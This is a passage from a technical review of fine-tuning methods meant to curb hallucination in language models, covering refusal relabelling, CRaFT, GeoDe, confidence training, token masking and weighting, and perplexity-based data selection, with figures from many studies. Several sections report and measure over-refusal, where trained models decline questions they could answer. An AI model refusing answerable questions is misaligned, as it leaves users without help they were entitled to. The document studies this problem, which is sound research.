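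On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented concepts, the R-Tuning models declined to answer 87% to 99%, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary SFT. These sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

UNIT_ref, Wu and colleagues' second method, applies the same idea to longer answers. Like UNIT_cut, it scores the uncertainty of each claim, but it lists the doubtful claims instead of removing them. In a biography of the minor painter, the target would keep 1874 as her birth year and then list that date among the doubtful facts. A reader gets the date and a reason to check it, whereas UNIT_cut would remove the date and a refusal would omit the whole biography.

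Becker and colleagues object that uncertainty scores are an imperfect proxy for a model's knowledge and may be only weakly related to it. Their criticism was of UNIT_cut, but it applies equally to UNIT_ref, which relies on the same kind of score. However, when a familiar fact is wrongly scored as uncertain, UNIT_cut loses a usable claim, while UNIT_ref trains the model to express doubt about it.

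### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues tested replacement on PaLM 2-S, using their training set of half Known and half Unknown examples. They changed the target of every Unknown example to "I don't know" and left the Known examples unchanged. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Targets for Unknown examples | Training length | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
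|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stopping | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

Relabelling the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" stopped longer training from lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered, although it answered slightly fewer. This is probably because the relabelled set has no new facts to memorise. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that relabelling could be the most promising of the remedies they tried, which also include early stopping and filtering.

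Relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half but also lowered right answers by about seven points, so the model must have refused some questions it could answer. If it had refused exactly the Unknown third of the test questions, almost none of which it had answered correctly before, and answered the rest as before, it would have answered about 67% of the test with about 64% accuracy. The relabelled model answered fewer questions and was slightly less accurate on them. The experiment covered one model and measured accuracy and refusals, not calibration.

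### Why refusals spread to answerable questions

This spread, called over-refusal, is the main objection to training on "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that relabelling every question a model got wrong with that answer lowered its share of right answers from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The paper attributes the drop to two conflicts in the training data.

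A static conflict arises when a model has similar internal representations of two questions but is trained to answer one and refuse the other. Two such questions ask which city an airport is in. For Chicago O'Hare International Airport, the model correctly answers "Chicago", so the target stays "Chicago". It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is wrong, so that target becomes "I don't know". The easiest way for the model to partly satisfy both targets is to become less likely to answer either question. Zhu and colleagues found that many refused examples had representations close to those of answered examples.

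A dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels don't. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the model first answers that one Scottish league team has a name ending in "United", when the reference answer is three. It later learns to give the right number, but its training target is still "I don't know". To see how often this might happen, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on only the MMLU questions that it already answered correctly and with certainty. The probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 would count, so the figure overstates how many questions became answerable.

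Their remedy, CRaFT, uses this trial run to choose the training examples. It leaves out questions that the model got wrong at first but improved on in the trial. Of the other questions the model gets wrong, CRaFT takes those it is least certain about and relabels them "I don't know". Of the questions the model gets right, CRaFT keeps those it is most certain about. CRaFT measures certainty by how concentrated the option probabilities are for multiple-choice questions, and by how similar ten sampled answers are for open questions.

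The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, as shares of all test questions. Refusals are whatever remains after right and wrong answers.

| Version of the model | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU refused | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Original, prompted to refuse if unsure | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33% | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25% |
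| Relabelled by correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 15% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 46% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a fix for over-refusal, but on both tests the model trained with it refused more often and gave fewer right answers than the model trained on data relabelled by correctness alone. Across their eight combinations of model and test set, CRaFT gave fewer right answers in seven. It does better on their own score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and weights the wrong answers by the original model's ratio of right to wrong. Llama 3 was right about twice as often as it was wrong on TriviaQA, so each wrong answer there cancels two right ones. By that measure, CRaFT scored 21.5 and relabelling by correctness alone scored 18.8.

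CRaFT relabels as refusals the failures on which the model is least certain, so it tends to leave out those on which the model is confidently wrong. Users most need a warning in these cases, but the training data then contain little that would teach the model to give one.

The proportion of refusals in the training data probably adds to the problem. Zhu and colleagues trained with four refusals for every answer. If Llama 3 got two thirds of the available questions right, as it did on the TriviaQA test, that mixture has eight times as many failures per correct answer as the available questions. For a type of question that the model answers correctly four times in five, random selection within the right and wrong groups would give two refusals for every answer. A model that learned those proportions exactly would decline these questions, although it had an 80% chance of getting each one right.

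### Leaving out the borderline cases

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's hidden states to decide which questions are clear enough to train on. They had an instruction-tuned model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a probe to predict from its internal state whether each answer was right. The probe draws a flat boundary between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. Their method, GeoDe, measures how far each remaining training question lies from that boundary:

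distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here x is the hidden state, and w and b are the probe's weights and bias. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary. It pairs those on the answerable side with their true answers and those on the other side with "I don't know". The reasoning is that labels near the boundary are unreliable because they include lucky guesses and answers marked wrong for their format. When An and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by distance, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6, little better than chance.

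The reliability score combines how well a fine-tuned model answers the questions the original model got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong. The table gives this score for Qwen3 8B after training on different selections of TriviaQA examples.

| Training examples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, labelled by correctness | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Nearest quarter to the boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |
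| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Ten sampled answers all right or all wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |

Selecting examples by their distance from the boundary modestly improves the data. A simple filter that keeps only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers gets about half of that improvement without a probe. Keeping too few examples lowers the score, which fell to 68.1 on TriviaQA when only the farthest 6.25% were kept.

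GeoDe discards the uncertain middle of the data, while Gekhman and colleagues got their best accuracy from MaybeKnown examples, which come from that middle. The two approaches may differ because a question the model sometimes gets right is good practice for retrieving a fact but a poor example of when to refuse. A developer could therefore keep the true answers to such questions and use "I don't know" only for questions the model clearly fails, though neither study tested this combination.

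When An and colleagues raised the share with true answers from 0.2 to 0.8 in a fixed set of 20,000 training examples, right and wrong answers both became more common. They conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate hallucination and over-refusal at the same time.

The loss of correct answers can be large. In one experiment, An and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the right answer along with each question. Before fine-tuning, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. After fine-tuning with the version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, it answered 51.5% correctly and 9.2% wrongly, so it lost about as many right answers as wrong ones. Simple relabelling by correctness left it with 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong. An and colleagues didn't measure the calibration of the fine-tuned models, and they name over-refusal as an unsolved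 problem.

### Teaching doubt with invented terms

Relabelling needs a test of what each model knows, and the result holds only for that model. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) avoids the test by asking about things that don't exist. The researchers started with 909 invented terms and kept the 676 that they couldn't find through three search engines or in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text. Some questions ask only about real terms. The rest pair a real term with an invented one, and their target answers, written by a stronger model, explain the real term and say that the invented one doesn't exist.

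The resulting dataset, HypoTermInstruct, has 11,151 questions. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel used 8,961 of them to replace ordinary examples in a general instruction set of about 69,000. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with and without the new questions, using 100 random training settings for each version. This gave 400 matched pairs, or 800 runs. The table gives the median change in each score, in points.

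| Starting model | Questions with unseen invented terms | Factual precision of biographies | MMLU accuracy | Explicit refusals about real terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | +1.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | +1.41 |

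Gemma's large gains are on questions that resemble the training questions but use new terms and topics. Factual precision, which depends on doubting claims about real people, rose by less than a point everywhere. Learning to notice invented names therefore seems to help only a little with real facts that a model hasn't stored. In a biography, the model has usually heard of the person, and the error is in a date or a job.

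Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel argue that over-refusal is not a concern, because the models engaged with real terms more often after training. Silent refusals, which they defined as answers that didn't mention the term, fell by 1.7 to 5.2 points, more than explicit refusals rose. But the target answers had to mention the terms in the question, so part of the improvement may come from learning to repeat them. The targets also teach the model to say that a term doesn't exist, which is itself a factual claim. That claim would be false for a real but obscure term, or one coined after pretraining, while "I don't recognise this" would be true. The base models also scored 1.9 and 2.3 points lower on a separate safety test. The study measured hallucination, accuracy and refusals, but did not check whether confidence matched accuracy.

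### Refusals compared with graded confidence

A refusal gives a user one bit of information, and Zhang and colleagues recognise the same limit in "sure" and "unsure". They suggest that a stated number would be more accurate. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 similar questions right, so 70 training targets end in "sure" and 30 in "unsure". The loss is lowest when the model gives "sure" a probability of 0.7, which is well calibrated. But if the model always writes the more probable word, a user reads "sure" 100 times, and 30 of those answers are wrong. A target that says "70%" puts the calibrated value in the text.

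*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) describes an early attempt at this with the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Each training input was a question with GPT-3's own answer, and the target was a confidence level equal to GPT-3's actual accuracy on that type of question, written as a number or as one of five phrases from "lowest" to "highest". The researchers scored calibration on other types of question, and noted that a weak enough model could look reasonably calibrated by giving 0% confidence every time.

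Later methods set the target confidence separately for each question. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), the target is the percentage of the model's sampled answers to that question that are correct, so 3 correct answers out of 10 give a target of 30. The loss covers only the tokens that state the confidence, so the model isn't trained to reproduce new facts. The paper reports lower ECE on reasoning tasks.

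A developer who also trains on the answers has to decide whether to include the wrong ones. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) describes a method that appends a calibrated confidence phrase to the model's own answers and fine-tunes on the result. Including wrong answers may teach the model to express low confidence, but it may also lower accuracy by training the model to repeat its mistakes. Without them, most of the targets would express high confidence.

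*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes CalibSFT, which trains the stated confidence on every response but trains the reasoning and answer only on correct ones. The model can thus learn to say "10%" after a wrong answer without learning to produce that answer. Training confidence only on correct responses made calibration, measured by ECE, worse. Training only the confidence statement gave much lower accuracy than the other versions. A confidence statement is only a few tokens long, so the reasoning can dominate the loss. CalibSFT therefore balances the loss between the parts of the response, and both ECE and AUROC were worse without this balancing.

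This ablation is the most direct evidence that keeping questions a model gets wrong helps calibration. However, it used reasoning problems, where a wrong answer may come from a calculation error. A model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer every time, and the study did not sort its questions by whether the base model knew the facts needed to answer them.

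## Down-weighting or masking unlikely tokens

CalibSFT changes how much each part of a response counts towards the loss. A developer can handle unfamiliar facts similarly, by keeping every question and answer but making particular tokens count less. Most such methods do this for tokens to which the model assigns low probability, on the theory that these carry information the model hasn't learned.

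### How strongly each token pulls

To predict the next token, a model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all tokens j

The loss on a target token y is −ln p_y, or −z_y + ln Σ exp(z_j). Its derivatives are

∂loss/∂z_y = p_y − 1

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k, for every other token k

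Training raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the words "was", "born" and "in" in the painter's biography, and 0.01 to the year 1874. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit then has a size of 0.1 for each of the three words, or 0.3 in total, and 0.99 for the year.

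Masking removes a token's loss, while weighting multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the size of the gradient on the target token's logit under the plain loss, with every token below a probability of 0.4 masked, and with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it.

| Probability of the target token | Plain loss | Masked below 0.4 | Weighted by its own probability |
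|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The weight reduces the gradient from the year 1874 by a factor of 100, making it no larger than the gradient from a token the model already predicts with probability 0.99. Tokens with probabilities near 0.5 have the largest weighted gradients.

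### Masking high-perplexity tokens

The mask in the table comes from Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They were trying to stop models from losing old skills while learning a new one, and did not set out to study hallucination. They had found that models forgot less when trained on their own correct answers, which have lower perplexity than human ones. To test whether perplexity was the reason, they masked the high-perplexity tokens in the human answers. Before training, they run the model over each answer once and exclude from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A single token's perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so this masks tokens with a probability below 0.4, which are 20% to 24% of the total.

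After ordinary fine-tuning on 374 Python problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost an average of 34.7% of its original score on four other tests, which covered mathematics, science questions and database queries. When fine-tuned with the mask, it lost 0.2%. Its programming score fell by 2.2% without the mask and rose by 3.2% with it. Gemma 2 2B lost an average of 38.2% on the other tests without the mask and gained 0.4% with it.

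Part of this benefit comes from changing the model less. Masking reduced the Euclidean norm of the total change in Llama's weights from 17.75 to 0.55. Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate 200 times lower also avoided most of the forgetting, losing 1.6% on the other tests. But the choice of tokens matters too, at least for Llama, which lost 40.4% when the researchers masked a random quarter of the tokens instead. Gemma lost only 8.6% with a random mask, so most of its improvement didn't depend on finding the surprising tokens.

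Masks also seem to suit only the model that produced them. When the researchers masked the tokens to which the larger Gemma 2 9B assigned low probability, the 2B model did worse than with its own mask. These results are all task scores, and the study did not measure calibration or factual precision.

### Weighting each token by its own probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced, multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for it:

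L = −Σ p_t · ln p_t

DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability p_t. Training treats this weight as a constant, so only the logarithm has a gradient. The plain loss, −log p_t, has the gradient −(1/p_t)·∇p_t, where ∇p_t is the direction that raises the target token's probability fastest. The weight cancels the 1/p_t and leaves −∇p_t, so DFT raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm.

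Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that the factor 1/p makes updates on improbable tokens excessively large and unstable. The table of pulls suggests a milder problem. A token's probability responds to its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), so the factor 1/p cancels and the pull on the logit is 1 − p. Improbable tokens still pull hardest under the plain loss, but their pull never exceeds 1.

DFT outperformed ordinary SFT on tests of mathematics and programming. After DFT on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math averaged 31.6% on five tests, compared with 18.0% after SFT and 15.9% before training. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 62.2% before training, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT. The mathematics scores are averages over 16 answers sampled at temperature 1, where a model can make fewer random errors just by concentrating its probability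 on likely tokens. Some of the mathematics gain may therefore come from sharper probabilities rather than better reasoning.

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The researchers explain that DFT "tends to reinforce the model's existing beliefs" and recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts. A developer who doesn't want a model to learn unfamiliar facts might welcome DFT's slow learning, but not the drop in accuracy. The researchers also say DFT improves calibration, but they don't report ECE or any other measure of it.

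Several later methods change the weight. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) puts some of them in one formula that multiplies each token's loss by 1 for SFT, p for DFT, and a value proportional to exp(−loss/τ) for TALR. Since the loss is −ln p, the TALR weight is proportional to p raised to the power 1/τ. TALR sets τ to the median loss per answer in the current batch, so if that median is 0.5, the weight is proportional to p² and improbable tokens count for even less than under DFT. *GFT* (2026) reduces the weight only below a confidence threshold and trains on the other tokens at full weight. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) samples several candidates for each token, rewards those that match the target, and can also lower the probability of plausible wrong ones.

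### Does an unlikely token mean an unknown fact?

A token can be unlikely for reasons unrelated to facts. Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that the words their trained model gave the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. In the mathematics data, the mask used by Wu, Tam and colleagues removed many symbols and numbers. One human solution in that data begins "Denote the roots", whereas Llama 3 begins "Let r₁ and r₂ be the roots". A model that favors its own wording may give the human opening a low probability even if it can do all the algebra.

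The start of a new reasoning step has a similar problem, because several next steps may be valid and split the probability between them. Masking these tokens can remove the steps that the developer wants to teach. A threshold of 0.4 would also mask the "2" in the earlier example of Paris's population, which had a probability of 0.3. The claim-conditioned probability in UNIT_cut, by contrast, allows for differences in wording.

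The opposite error occurs when an unfamiliar fact contains likely tokens. A model that can't name the capital of Toledo District may give "Punta" a low probability but, given "Punta", will probably give "Gorda" a high one. Masking unlikely tokens then excludes "Punta" from the loss but still trains the model on "Gorda".

Masking the right token removes only part of what an example teaches. If the developer masks "1874", the model doesn't learn a false or unsupported date, and its probabilities over years stay roughly where pretraining left them. But it still trains on "was born in", so it still learns to begin a sentence that needs a year. If Kang and colleagues are right that models learn how to respond to unfamiliar questions, this could teach the model to answer them even when it doesn't know the answer. None of the masking or weighting studies tested this.

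Like the NLL threshold that Kang and colleagues used, a threshold on token probability can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that is confidently wrong. The entropy of the model's prediction can, because the model spreads probability widely only when it doesn't know. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) uses two masks, one for tokens where the model's prediction has the highest entropy and one for tokens where the model being trained has moved furthest from a reference model. The masking is meant to keep SFT from narrowing the model's range of outputs before reinforcement learning.

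### SEAL: a token for rejecting the target

SEAL, short for selective abstention learning, targets what the model fails to predict but doesn't ignore it. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add a reject token to the vocabulary. Whenever the target is not the model's most probable token, training moves a share α of the target probability to the reject token:

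α = 0.5 · (1 − p_target / p_top)

p_top is the probability of the token the model considers most likely. If the model gives 1874 a probability of 0.01 and its most likely year 0.9, α is 0.49. Roughly half of the upward pull then goes to 1874 and half to the reject token. An extra term in the loss penalises the reject token whenever the model predicts the target correctly.

α is much larger when the model is confidently wrong than when it doesn't know the answer. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred candidate years, the target is as probable as the favourite, so α is 0 and SEAL trains on the unknown year at full strength. Real predictions are rarely that even, but with a probability of 0.01 on the target and 0.03 on the favourite, α is only 0.33.

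The trained model answers using beam search, which compares eight candidate answers as the model writes them, and it penalises those in which the reject token was probable along the way. It doesn't write the reject token itself. Huang, Feng and colleagues trained three base models on short questions and, separately, on long answers, both drawn from Wikipedia. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of figures show accuracy, and the last shows factual precision.

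| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.0% | 37.3% | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 64.1% | 35.7% | 32.3% | 25.0% |
| SFT on familiar examples only | 65.4% | 38.3% | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's training, ordinary decoding | 65.6% | 36.9% | 36.3% | 27.4% |
| SEAL's training and penalty | 66.5% | 39.5% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

With ordinary decoding, SEAL did about as well as leaving out the unfamiliar examples. Its lead over that filter comes from the penalty and the beam search, which the filtered model did not use. The biographies also lost much of their content in every version. The base model made 29 true claims per biography, compared with 14 after ordinary SFT and 18 with SEAL.

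Huang, Feng and colleagues describe the reject token as well calibrated, based on 500 questions about obscure and well-known subjects. Its probability was below 0.1 on 75.2% of the questions Llama 3 8B could answer, and it was among the three most probable tokens on 77.8% of those the model couldn't. These figures show that the token reacts to unfamiliar questions. But the two groups were measured differently, and a token can rank third with a probability below 0.1. Neither figure compares confidence with the share of right answers, and the study reported no ECE.

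### PRISM: holding back confidence on risky claims

PRISM works on tokens that the model already prefers. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, split each training answer into small factual claims and give each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher where its facts have weaker support. A sentence that relies on an earlier one inherits that sentence's risk if it is higher. The model then trains with the ordinary loss on the whole answer, plus a penalty on risky factual tokens:

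penalty = risk · (−ln(1 − p_target))

The penalty grows as the model becomes more certain of the target. Two gates decide whether it applies:

- the target must already be the model's most probable token
- the target must remain the most probable after PRISM multiplies its probability by 1 − risk and shares the remainder among the other tokens.

If a target has a probability of 0.6 and its strongest rival has 0.2, a risk of 0.3 would lower the target to 0.42 and raise the rival to 0.29, so the penalty applies. A risk of 0.6 would lower the target to 0.24 and raise the rival to 0.38, so the second gate blocks the penalty. A claim with a risk of 1 is never penalized, because its target would drop to zero. The gate is meant to stop the penalty from steering the model towards another answer, but it also exempts the claims with the least support.

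If the model gives an unfamiliar year a probability of 0.01, the year fails the first gate, so PRISM initially trains on it with the ordinary loss alone. The penalty starts only when training has made the year the model's most likely token, and from then on it acts as a soft ceiling on the year's probability. If a fifth of the tokens are factual, the risk is 0.3 and the penalty has the weight of 0.1 that Xu and colleagues recommend, the penalty and the ordinary loss balance at a probability of about 0.87. The ordinary loss alone would keep pushing the probability towards 1.

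Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on chat prompts with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Their factual score averages accuracy on PopQA and TriviaQA with the result of a detector that checks answers against supplied text.

| Base model | Ordinary SFT | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
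| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM scored highest each time, by small margins. On Qwen3 4B, its score ranged from 73.7 to 74.5 as the researchers varied the penalty weight from 0.01 to 1, with no steady trend, so its half-point gain over ordinary SFT may be noise. SEAL, in a version without beam search, beat ordinary SFT on only one of the three models here.

Each question also came with five retrieved passages, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models recalled from memory or whether they guessed when they did not know the answer. Xu and colleagues did not measure calibration, although their penalty acts directly on token probability.

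### Sharpening what the model already believes

Favouring likely tokens can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model can't answer or tell apart 100 training questions, and the target is B for 60 of them and C for 40. The plain loss is lowest when the model puts 0.6 on B and 0.4 on C, which is calibrated if later questions have the same mix. DFT increases the target's probability instead of its logarithm, so training pushes up 0.6 · P(B) + 0.4 · P(C), which is largest when P(B) is 1. A model trained all the way to this point answers B with complete confidence and is right 60% of the time.

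Masking can also make the model overconfident. If the model initially gives B a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.2, a threshold of 0.4 masks all 40 C targets. The remaining 60 targets are all B, so the loss on them is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 1, because the mask has removed the evidence that the model was often wrong.

On the training data of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, ordinary SFT mainly raised the probabilities of tokens that had been improbable, whereas DFT moved more tokens into both the highest and the lowest probability groups. One would expect this polarisation from a loss that favours likely tokens. The researchers didn't check whether the confident tokens were right, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about calibration.

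Wu, Tam and colleagues measured how much the wording overlapped among four answers to each of 100 mathematics questions. The overlap score rose from 20 for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct to 40 after plain fine-tuning and 41 after fine-tuning with the mask, while accuracy rose from 45% to 57% and 58%, respectively. The mask therefore added little sharpening beyond plain fine-tuning in that test, although similar wording is only a loose proxy for confidence.

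None of the studies of DFT, masking, SEAL or PRISM reports ECE after training. The closest direct evidence is on label smoothing, which Huang, Lu and colleagues found to lower ECE for every combination of model and instruction set they tried, with little loss of accuracy. If smoothing reserves a share ε of the probability for other tokens, the gradient pushes up the target token's logit with a strength of about 1 − ε − p, where p is the model's probability for that token. At ε = 0.1, a target with p = 0.01 is still pushed up with strength 0.89, compared with 0.99 under the plain loss, but a target with p = 0.95 is pushed down. Smoothing thus mainly restrains tokens the model already finds likely and leaves surprising ones nearly untouched, while DFT and masking do the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that confidence keeps rising on familiar examples, which also suggests restraining the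 likely tokens. Of the methods that target factual tokens, PRISM comes closest to smoothing, but it restrains only claims labelled risky.

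## Selecting instruction data by perplexity and difficulty scores

Masking and weighting act on single tokens, but developers also use a base model's probabilities to score whole examples and accept or reject them. They usually do this to save compute or improve quality, not to preserve calibration. The scores depend on how well the base model predicts each target, so selecting by them may unintentionally change the mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts.

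### Perplexity selection

An example's perplexity is the exponential of its SFT loss, so computing it takes only one pass through the model. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 4 means it gave the tokens a typical probability of one quarter.

Researchers disagree about which perplexity range to keep. *Instruction Mining* (2023) treats high perplexity as a sign of poor quality, because it suggests that the model rarely met such text in pretraining. A baseline in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) takes the highest-perplexity examples first. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses a rule that keeps the 30th to 60th percentiles, and *InstructDiff* (2026) tries the lowest, middle and highest tenths as separate baselines. *Data Whisperer* (2025) describes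 a selection method whose chosen 1% had lower perplexity than the full data on all three tasks examined, and suggests that easy examples help most when few examples are used. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) finds no generally accepted definition of difficulty.

Hard examples have no clear advantage over random ones. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. They used five scores, including perplexity, to select the hardest examples. Random selection was usually competitive with these methods and often best.

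Pandia and colleagues think the difficulty scores pick examples that are too alike. To test this, they clustered the training examples by the model's hidden states and measured how much each subset's distribution over the clusters differed from that of the full data. Models trained on subsets that differed more were less accurate, with rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90. Some of this may reflect size, since a larger subset tends both to match the full data better and to train a better model. But a method that takes one example from each cluster did at least as well as random selection, and it beat every other method on a mixture of many tasks when the budget was small. A familiarity filter can distort the mix of questions in the same way, but the study measured only accuracy, not calibration.

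### The instruction-following difficulty score

Perplexity is high for any answer that is hard to predict, even if the instruction is easy to follow. The instruction-following difficulty score (IFD), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced, tries to separate the two by comparing how well the model predicts an answer A with and without its instruction Q:

IFD = loss(A | Q) / loss(A)

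Each loss is the average NLL per token. A score near 1 means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the answer, and a score near 0 means it helps a lot. Li and colleagues drop examples that score above 1, because the instruction makes the answer harder to predict and probably doesn't match it. They keep the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of the rest. In the original method, they first train the model for one pass on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions.

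In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate the score by dividing perplexities instead of losses, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also calls it a ratio form of perplexity. The loss and perplexity versions discard the same examples at the cut-off of 1 but rank the rest differently. The table applies both formulas to the losses that Li and colleagues (2023) give for five Alpaca examples.

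| Training example | Loss with instruction | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the coronavirus | 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| A poem about an unseen force | 3.337 | 3.970 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| A summary of a talk about car maintenance | 0.599 | 1.667 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| "Frustration", as the emotion in a tweet | 0.601 | 6.593 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
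| The opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.026 | 0.497 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

For the coronavirus poem, the ratio of losses is 0.696/0.761, or 0.91. The perplexities are e^0.696 = 2.01 and e^0.761 = 2.14, and their ratio is 0.94. The published score is 0.928, which matches neither ratio.

The Austen quotation ranks last when IFD divides losses and second when it divides perplexities. The ratio of perplexities depends only on the difference between the two losses, which can't be large when the model already predicts the text well without an instruction. Dividing perplexities therefore favors memorized text more than dividing losses does. A developer who wants to know how IFD scores familiar data has to check which version the code uses.

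Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the roughly 2,600 Alpaca examples with the highest ratio of losses. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the resulting model won 34.7% of the time, against 26.5% for the model trained on all 52,000 examples. The next table compares the model trained on the selected examples with models trained on other subsets of the same size. The last two columns show how many times, out of 100 prompts, human judges preferred one model's answer to the other's, leaving out ties.

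| Training examples | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Judges preferred the highest-IFD model | Judges preferred this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest IFD, 5% | 36.5 | 38.3 | – | – |
| Random 5% | 32.9 | 36.7 | 58 | 19 |
| Lowest IFD, 5% | 34.8 | 35.3 | 87 | 5 |
| Highest loss, 5% | 35.4 | 26.7 | 76 | 9 |
| All examples | 41.7 | 39.6 | 49 | 26 |

Perplexity selection, which chooses the examples with the highest loss, led to a score ten points lower than random selection on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. It also did badly in *Superfiltering* (Li et al., 2024), which compared each model with one trained on all the data. The score was wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, plus 1, so a score of 1 means the two models were equally good. Models trained on 5% of Alpaca scored 0.26 with perplexity selection, 0.94 with random selection and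 1.13 with IFD.

Judges may have preferred the model trained on the highest-IFD data partly because its answers were longer. The instructions with the highest scores mostly ask for stories, lists and explanations, while those with the lowest ask the model to rewrite or edit a sentence. The judges, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, were told to consider the level of detail when they compared answers. Si and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B on the highest-IFD 5% of Alpaca raised the number of statements per biography from 17.1 to 21.0. Training on the selected data gave an MMLU score five points lower than training on the full set.

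### Choosing the likeliest answer

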